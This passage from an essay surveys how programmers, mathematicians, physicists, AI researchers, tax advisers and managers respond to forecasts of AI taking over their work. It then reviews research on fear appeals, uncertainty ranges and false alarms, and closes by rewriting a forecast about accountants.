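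The case has also become a standard reason for dismissing forecasts about AI, which may be a mistake. A student who entered medical school in 2016 will probably work until about 2060. If software takes over most radiology work in 2040, she will lose the second half of her career even though Hinton was badly wrong about the date.

### Programmers

Programmers have adopted AI tools faster than they have become worried about their jobs. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, with about 49,000 responses, 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 64% did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68% a year earlier. More respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it. In an early 2026 survey of about 900 readers of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, 95% used AI every week and 55% regularly used agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These readers probably use AI more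 than most programmers do, because the newsletter covers new tools.

Even senior programmers have felt uneasy. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He is one unusually prominent person, but Hartley and colleagues' survey also suggests that programmers have reason to worry, since AI users who were more fearful were more likely to use AI for programming. The fall in computer science enrolment may mean that students are worried too.

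Programmers can misjudge how AI affects even their own work. In early 2025 the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers refused to do some tasks without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret. Such refusals are better evidence of programmers' reliance on AI than their survey answers.

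### Mathematicians and physicists in 2026

Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*). On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and on 6 October it released 372 results at once. Mathematicians have responded with denial, grief, attempts to redefine the job, and adoption, often several at a time. Baker (2026) calls himself angry, in mourning and excited in one post, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*.

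Baker also writes that some colleagues have been in denial, insisting that AI is overhyped and the old ways can continue. People whose doubt is justified respond when the evidence they asked for arrives. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptics said they would panic when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He complains that some now deny having doubted it and name a new feat that will change their minds. He doesn't name them, so readers can't check how many people have done this.

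Other skeptics have given reasons for their doubts, even if later events counted against some of them. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, argued in August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That claim was specific enough that the autumn's proofs counted heavily against it. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), from the physics blog 4gravitons, responds to a forecast about AI replacing theoretical physicists by Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic. As the title suggests, a capability forecast cannot settle when that will happen, because universities and governments decide how many theorists to pay.

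Professionals can also choose not to try the technology. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics but has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). She acknowledges that AI could both help and harm physics, but she has given up an expert's main advantage over the public, which is being able to test the software herself.

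Much of the grief is about losing an activity rather than an income. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who says mathematics by machines doesn't bring her the same awe or joy, and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) describes his mixed feelings about a batch of results that included a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In Jacobs's equation, a professor with a secure post keeps her salary but loses part of the job's value to her beyond pay.

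Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to the news that AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for most of her career. Their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". She found the paper horribly written and its central construction alien, but she also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas. Aaronson thinks two things made the news easier for her. She had always believed the conjecture was true when many colleagues doubted it, and everybody in the field now faces the same situation. The second reason fits research on status, which finds that people judge their standing by comparing themselves with others.

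Younger mathematicians have more practical worries. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), nearly 70% of the 268 who replied said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the pace of AI had reduced their motivation. The survey took place before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

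Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats the 70% as a sign that the field is dying. But respondents were asked whether their probability of staying had changed, so a student who went from 60% to 55% counts the same as one who has already applied for a job at a bank. The survey also began in one department and spread by word of mouth, which probably attracted the most worried people. Even so, a fall in motivation among people who have already chosen mathematics is a bad sign, because they are the ones who would have to adapt.

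In September the mathematician Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, warned an audience of about 150 at Berkeley, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist." They responded with anger and so many questions that he couldn't get through a slide without interruption, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). One student was unsure what the takeaway was. The extended parallel process model predicts this reaction to a severe threat that comes without a clear way to respond. The audience also had good reason to be wary, because Ono's company gains if people believe him.

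Other mathematicians have tried to redefine the job around what AI does not yet do. Before the autumn's proofs, Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the real product of mathematicians was always understanding rather than theorems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it treats mathematicians as spectators. He wants them to decide which mathematics is worth doing. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind similarly told a physics meeting that asking good questions is, at least so far, "100% our domain", according to Physics World.

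This may be adaptive, or it may be a retreat to whatever work machines can't yet do. In a 2014 book, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote that if machines took over much of today's research, mathematicians would simply reclassify it as "computation". Understanding AI notes that this had worked for decades. It worked because there was always harder mathematics that machines couldn't do, but Baker expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the best people.

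Mathematicians whose job is redefined would still need someone to employ them. Baker points out that most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because undergraduates take mathematics classes, so teaching looks like the safest part of the job. It is less clear who would pay thousands of people to choose interesting questions. Mathematicians have begun to act together, and Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes a declaration of the field's values backed by Tao and the International Mathematical Union.

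Adoption is furthest advanced among the theoretical physicists whom Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, interviewed. One of them, Suvrat Raju, collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, for less than $3 each, and found mistakes in the human solutions. Raju slept badly for a couple of nights out of astonishment, excitement and fear. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers a day and keeps AI agents running around the clock. (OpenAI gives him his subscription free.)

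Raju has also stopped taking new doctoral students for now, according to the Chinese site Huxiu, which adds that students have traditionally built their intuition by doing calculations. A field can therefore lose newcomers even if no students are scared away, because the people who admit them have lost confidence in the training.

People can adopt AI without liking it. Among the young mathematicians who used AI in their research, more than half disliked it and over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month from modest stipends. 凤凰网 attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Each student may be right to pay, but if they all do, none gains an advantage and all have less money.

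These accounts come from few people:

| Source | Whose reactions | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Brandenberger and colleagues | Graduate students and postdocs in mathematics | 268 |
| Quanta Magazine | Audience of one talk at Berkeley | About 150, few of them quoted |
| Kagan-Kans | Theoretical physicists | 7 |
| Baker | Himself and two colleagues | 3 |
| Aaronson | Himself and his wife | 2 |
| Yuen | Himself | 1 |

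Most of the people named are professors, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to write a blog post. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) tried to link mathematicians' opinions to their job security and other circumstances, but he warned that his survey would not be rigorous. Nobody yet knows what share of mathematicians are grieving, adapting or taking no notice.

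### AI researchers

AI researchers should be the best placed to foresee their own replacement, and in 2016 they thought it was far off. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 of them about when machines would do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The typical researcher gave even odds that machines would outdo truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. AI researcher came last of the occupations in the survey, several decades after surgeon.

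This may be a self–other gap, or it may reflect a reasonable belief that research is more open-ended than selling shoes. The researchers' forecasts about mathematics suggest that they also greatly underestimated progress on intellectual work in general. They expected AI to write theorems and proofs fit for the best journals in about 2060, and it did so in 2026. Their forecast for lorry driving was, if anything, too early. They could therefore have expected AI to take a long time to do their own jobs without any wishful thinking.

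Grace and her colleagues also ran the 2023 survey that put the automation of every occupation in 2116, although its 2,778 respondents gave earlier dates than before for most milestones. Interviews from 2025 suggest a change of view. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group was small and selected, and naming a risk does not show when the researchers expect it to happen.

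Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work. One said it felt like coming to work every day to "put myself out of a job". AI has improved greatly since then, so they can probably hand over a much larger share now.

Many staff at AI companies also have a kind of insurance that Josephine Yu lacks, because they own shares in their employer that should be worth more if AI replaces them. This makes it easier for them to accept a forecast of their own obsolescence, and gives them a financial reason to believe in rapid progress.

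### Employers and managers

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. Most of these advisers run their own small firms, so they decide what happens to other people's jobs as well as their own. The researchers asked them what share of the core tasks in four occupations machines could do. They then showed three randomly chosen groups some or all of the ratings by the institute that rated jobs in Lergetporer and colleagues' experiment. A fourth group saw only their own guesses.

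| Occupation | Expert rating | Advisers who guessed lower | Average rise after seeing all four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The figure for tax advisers is more informative than the one for clerks, where only an answer of exactly 100% could avoid being too low. Almost all the advisers guessed too low for their own occupation, and they revised that guess less than their guess for their clerks. Those who had started furthest below the 62% did not revise noticeably more than the rest, though they would have if they had taken the number seriously. Brüll and colleagues suggest that firms have stronger convictions about highly skilled jobs. Advisers may also know things about their work that a list of tasks leaves out.

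The advisers did not change their hiring or firing plans, and Brüll and colleagues found no change in job advertisements either. The advisers did expect higher revenue and profit, and they became more likely to plan staff training and the use of AI. German tax advisers mostly charge fees from a fixed schedule, so a firm with faster clerks earns more by serving more clients and has a reason to keep the clerks. But wage expectations hardly rose, so the clerks would gain little from the extra work. Only about 2% of the 80,000 addresses on the mailing list yielded a usable answer, and firms interested in the subject were probably the most likely to reply.

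Managers responded quite differently to news about lost jobs. In November 2025, for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. The videos presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. Before watching, over 70% felt positive about AI and only 13% expected it mainly to replace labour.

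The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. It also reduced their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations. A wish to protect staff would not by itself explain why managers planned to hire less, and a wish to replace people with AI would not explain why they planned to use less of it.

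Merritt and colleagues think the managers were trying to preserve the status quo, and the effects were largest among those who had planned to hire. Waiting may also have seemed sensible, since a manager who has just heard that software could soon do a job has reason to put off filling it, even if she doesn't want the software. The managers answered straight after the video, so the effect may fade. If it lasts, a displacement forecast could reduce hiring even at a firm that never buys AI.

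The two experiments' results may differ because most of the tax advisers own their firms and would keep the extra profit, whereas the managers may have been thinking of their own teams or their own jobs. The messages also differed, as the tax advisers saw a capability estimate and the managers watched a video about displacement. No experiment has given both messages to both kinds of employer, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

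## How to tell people about a threat to their livelihood

A forecaster who warns people about a threat to their work should aim to give them accurate beliefs and help them reduce their losses. Forecasters can easily mistake alarm for success, but a warning hasn't helped a transcriptionist who becomes terrified of software and stops reading about it. Information can also help people who had greatly overestimated the danger by easing their worry, as it probably did for some respondents when Arntz and colleagues told them about research on robots.

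Average results can hide this kind of success. Suppose the best estimate of both Ruth's and Denise's risk is 15%, but Ruth believes hers is 2% and Denise believes hers is 28%. If a forecast brings both to 15%, each has corrected a 13-point error, but their average has not changed, so a researcher who compared averages would report no effect. Real workers' beliefs vary even more. The American workers Golin and Rauh surveyed put their chance of losing a job to automation at 35% on average, but 18% were not worried at all and 38% put the chance above 50%. A trial should therefore measure how far each person ends up from the best estimate, whereas most trials measure how far people moved in the direction the message pushed them.

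### Trials of frightening messages

The largest body of trials comes from public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, some people received a frightening message and others a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This means about 61% of the people who received one scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

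Fear-based messages had an effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement (an assurance that the recommended action works or that the reader can carry it out) and 0.21 when they did not. They were also about twice as effective when they recommended a single step, such as a vaccination, as when they recommended a repeated one, such as regular exercise. Raising fear from moderate to high did not increase the effect (−0.05), though only 21 samples tested this and the margin of error was wide. Messages reliably affected behaviour when they stressed both the severity of the harm and the reader's own risk, but not when they stressed severity alone.

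Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening messages reliably backfired. Their critics Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013), which counted only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, presents the critics' view as the conclusion of the field.

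The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Finding that threat has no effect without efficacy is different from finding that it does harm, and Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour. They also pooled messages that had no efficacy statement but whose readers often already knew the remedy, as smokers know that quitting helps. An accountant who reads that her occupation is disappearing may not know what would help, so the 0.21 is probably too high for forecasts of obsolescence.

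The difference can be large. In one of the pooled trials, by Wong and Cappella, fear had no effect (−0.01) on the 277 people whose messages gave them little efficacy, and an effect of 0.81 on the 278 people whose messages gave them more.

The finding that fear does not backfire covers only attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A worker may be just as willing to retrain after reading a frightening article and still avoid the next one. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the most defensive reactions when strong fear was combined with low efficacy, as the extended parallel process model predicts.

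Frightening messages seem to be more effective when they include evidence that the recommended action works, but encouraging people by telling them they are capable of the action doesn't seem to help. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) compared the two kinds of statement across 158 groups with 19,736 people. Messages had an effect of 0.35 when they included evidence that the action works, and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. The encouragement made no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). Perhaps people learn little from a stranger's encouragement but a lot from hearing that a course raises pay. However, only one study varied the two kinds of statement independently, so other differences between the messages could explain the result.

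About 80% of those messages concerned health, and roughly half the samples were people aged 18 to 22. The eleven comparisons about the environment and society had an average effect of only 0.06. Those topics are closer to forecasts about work, although retraining benefits the person who does it, while protecting the environment mostly benefits others.

Researchers have also seldom checked what people do after a trial. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one measured whether anyone got vaccinated. In that trial, a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than a plain one.

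### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or messages about climate change, or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature. One of the eleven was a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of warming. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. To measure effort as well as stated views, the researchers also let them do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, each of which paid for a tree.

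| Outcome | Best of the eleven | Its effect | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points | Between 0 and +2.3 points |
| Support for policies (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points | Between 0 and +2.6 points overall, but negative among people with low or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | The gloomy message | +12.1% | +12.1% |
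| Pages of number-checking | None | None | Fewer pages |

The exercises that most increased belief and policy support also reduced the number of pages people completed. A researcher who measured only opinions would have missed this reduction and recommended the exercises.

Tiredness is probably part of the explanation. The four exercises that reduced tree planting were the longest, and the number-checking came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not. Just over half of the comparison group had completed all eight pages, which left little room for improvement. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that a vivid account of disaster may make planting a tree feel futile. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

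Gloomy messages clearly succeeded only at getting people to share. People who judge their forecasts by how widely they spread will therefore learn to write gloomy ones, and the AI forecasts most people see are probably the ones that spread best.

Expert intuition about what will work is a poor substitute for testing. In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on American participants' beliefs and policy support better than members of the public did. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately, even compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. Popular ideas can also fail. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both encourage, did not change their behaviour. An online calculator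 that scores workers' exposure to AI might also fail to change what they do if it doesn't suggest ways to respond.

### Probabilities, ranges and words

A forecaster who is unsure can use a word such as "likely", a percentage or a range. Words alone are the worst choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "likely" as at least 66%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries, who took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' estimates closer to the intended ones.

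People interpret words like "unlikely" differently, and this can change their decisions. Suppose a retraining course costs $3,000 and would be worth $15,000 to anyone who loses her job, so it pays off on average if the risk of a layoff is above 20%. A forecaster tells Ruth and Denise, who face the same risk, that a layoff is "unlikely". Ruth takes this to mean 5% and doesn't enrol, while Denise takes it to mean 30% and enrols. One of them has made the wrong choice because the forecaster didn't give a number.

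Many experts avoid numbers because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this by giving 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

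| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Trust fell slightly with the range and more with the verbal hedge, and only the first fall could have been chance. A second experiment found the same for trust in the number but not for trust in the writers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of 10,519 people, found that a range around Covid-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the figures but did not change trust in their source.

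These experiments concerned facts about the present, and their ranges were narrow. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, and the widest range van der Bles and colleagues used was twice that. An honest range for the number of accountants in 2030 would be much wider, and readers might conclude that the forecaster knows nothing. Some readers distrust ranges in any case. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

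A forecaster should still give the range, because a reader who wrongly trusts a precise figure is not better informed. The range should also reflect disagreement between methods, because a forecaster who reports only one method's margin of error will be too confident. The 47% and 9% estimates for American jobs came from different methods, and *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) is about how the choice of model determines such forecasts.

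Forecasts should also give probabilities for several dates. A single date, such as "by 2030", doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster could write that the chance of half an occupation's jobs disappearing is 2% by 2030, 15% by 2035 and 35% by 2045 (these figures are invented). A student could then see that she should probably take the threat seriously, and a 60-year-old that she can probably ignore it.

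### What a missed date costs

Meteorologists have long studied wrong warnings. In the early 2010s, about three-quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms, and many officials feared that people would stop taking cover. There was little evidence of this until Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. Those places may have differed in other ways, but the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to prepare. It adds that agencies can limit this scepticism by being open.

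Nautilus reports that the evacuation siren in Carnation, an American town, has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident named Becker said that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said.

Giving the probability of a threat seems to help people trust the warning. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that included a probability, even after false alarms.

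Bayes' rule shows why a probability should help. Suppose Ruth thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless. When a careful forecaster announces without qualification that something will happen by a certain year, it does so 60% of the time. For a careless one, the figure is 10%. The year passes and nothing happens. Ruth's belief that the forecaster is careful should fall from 50% to

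0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%

and after a second miss to about 16%. Now suppose the forecaster had given the event a 30% chance. If he is careful, it fails to happen 70% of the time, and if he is careless it still fails to happen 90% of the time. Ruth's belief should fall only to

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%

The drawback of this protection is that no single outcome can show a 30% forecast to be wrong. Forecasters who give probabilities should therefore publish all of them with the outcomes, so outsiders can check whether about three in ten of the 30% forecasts came true.

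Forecasts about AI that name a year have already eroded some trust, as Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists did. In the experiment UC Merced describes, the earliest date Menon and Zhang showed Americans was 2026, and Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs runs to 2030.

A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour, but a forecast about jobs takes years. One agency also issues nearly all tornado warnings, while dozens of unrelated people make forecasts about jobs, so a listener may blame a careful economist for an executive's mistake. Forecasts that were too cautious have also left people unprepared, as happened to mathematicians in 2026. A forecaster who responds to false alarms by staying silent until she is certain will warn people too late, after they have paid for their degrees.

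### Who should deliver the forecast

The credibility of the source may change how well a frightening message works, at least in health. Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection includes three studies that varied it. The figures are effects in standard deviations:

| Study | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Fukada (1975), low efficacy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Fukada (1975), high efficacy | 0.31 | 0.89 |
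| de Hoog and colleagues (2008) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Umeh (2012) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Each figure is based on 30 to 134 people, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but three of the four favour the more credible source.

In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the closest test involving work, the stated source made no clear difference. For a figure 100 points above the worker's own estimate, support for redistribution rose by 0.31 standard deviations when the source was people in similar jobs and by 0.14 when it was Oxford economists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both sources were plausible and neither had anything to sell, so we can't infer how workers would react to the same figure from an AI company.

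A company that sells the technology it says will replace workers gains if employers believe its forecast, although an alarming forecast also makes regulation and lawsuits more likely. The company's interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether the forecast overstates or understates the threat.

Anthropic and OpenAI know what their unreleased systems can do, so they are good sources on capability if they let outsiders test those systems. They know much less about how many accountants a firm in Ohio will keep. The firm knows that, but it has its own reason to be reassuring. A statistical agency doesn't have the AI companies' inside knowledge, but it doesn't share their stake in the forecast either. The best arrangement is probably for AI developers to publish evidence on capability, an independent body to use it to forecast employment, and employers to announce their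 own plans. Forecasters should also disclose their stake alongside the forecast, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps workers judge AI forecasts more accurately.

Experts are most useful as messengers when the public is mistaken about a threat. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the public and AI experts largely agree that AI threatens the jobs of cashiers, journalists and factory workers, but differ widely over truck drivers. Telling cashiers that experts are worried will therefore probably change few minds.

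### Rewriting a forecast about accountants

The forecast "AI will replace most accountants by 2030" could mean that software will do accountants' tasks or that accountants will lose their jobs. For more than half of them to lose their jobs, employment would have to fall by about 16% a year for the four years that remain. Half of teamsters' jobs took ten years to disappear, even after trucks had become common. AI could spread faster than trucks did, but a forecaster who expects it to should give reasons.

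A professional body might write this instead, with figures of its own in place of these invented ones:

> Software can already do much of the bookkeeping, account reconciliation and routine tax preparation that accountants do. Clients and regulators still rely on people to settle disputed cases and sign audits. For every 100 accounting jobs today, we expect about 95 at the end of 2030. We think there is an 80% chance that the number will be between 80 and 106, and a 2% chance that it will be below 50. We will update this forecast every January. We will lower it if large firms cut graduate hiring by a quarter two years running, or if regulators allow software to sign audits. We will raise it if firms that use the software take on more clients and keep hiring. You could ask a local college which technical courses you could take in the evenings. Among laid-off workers in one American study,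 a year of such courses raised later pay by about 14% for men and 29% for women. If your firm stops replacing people who leave, you could also start applying elsewhere before it announces layoffs. Workers with two months' notice earned about 10% more in their next jobs than similar workers with none.

The first paragraph names tasks because "accountant" covers very different kinds of work, and two accountants may face quite different risks. Brüll and colleagues used ratings by German experts, who judged that software could do all of a tax clerk's core tasks but only 57% of an auditor's. *AI and jobs* (2025) adds that ratings of whole occupations can miss how much tasks vary within an occupation. Task complexity also matters, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors? How Task Complexity Reduces Automation Risk* (2026), an experiment with managers at German firms.

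Because of Bigsby and Albarracín's results, the two steps come with evidence that they work but no assurance that the reader can carry them out. Each begins with a single action because one-time recommendations did better in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data. The evidence on both steps comes from Americans who had lost their jobs, or were about to, in earlier decades, and AI may since have lowered the value of some technical courses.

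Most of the support for the new version comes from outside the world of work:

| Change | Evidence | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and a figure for the reader's own occupation | Exposed German workers became more interested in training after seeing their occupation's rating | Work, but only intentions |
| A probability | People trusted and followed warnings more | Snow and ice only |
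| A range in numbers | Little or no loss of trust, unlike a verbal hedge | Statistics about the present only |
| Numbers in place of "likely" | Readers' estimates came closer to the intended ones | Climate reports only |
| What would change the forecast | Openness seems to limit scepticism after false alarms | Hazard warnings, and only indirectly |
| Two steps, with evidence that they work | Stronger effects on intentions and behaviour | Mostly health |

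The new version is also nearly thirty times as long as the old one, and most people will see only a headline. The forecaster should write that headline herself and include the range, for example "AI may cut accounting jobs by about 5% by 2030 (range: 20% fewer to 6% more)". This headline will probably spread less well than the original.

A professional body could test cheaply whether the rewriting helps by sending the old sentence to a random half of its members and the new text to the other half. If 10% of the first group would take a course within a year, detecting a rise to 13% in the second would require about 1,800 people in each group. The body should check enrolment records rather than ask members whether they intend to enrol. It should also ask members what they expect to happen to their jobs, because the new text could lower enrolment by reassuring people who had been needlessly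 frightened, which would also be a good result.
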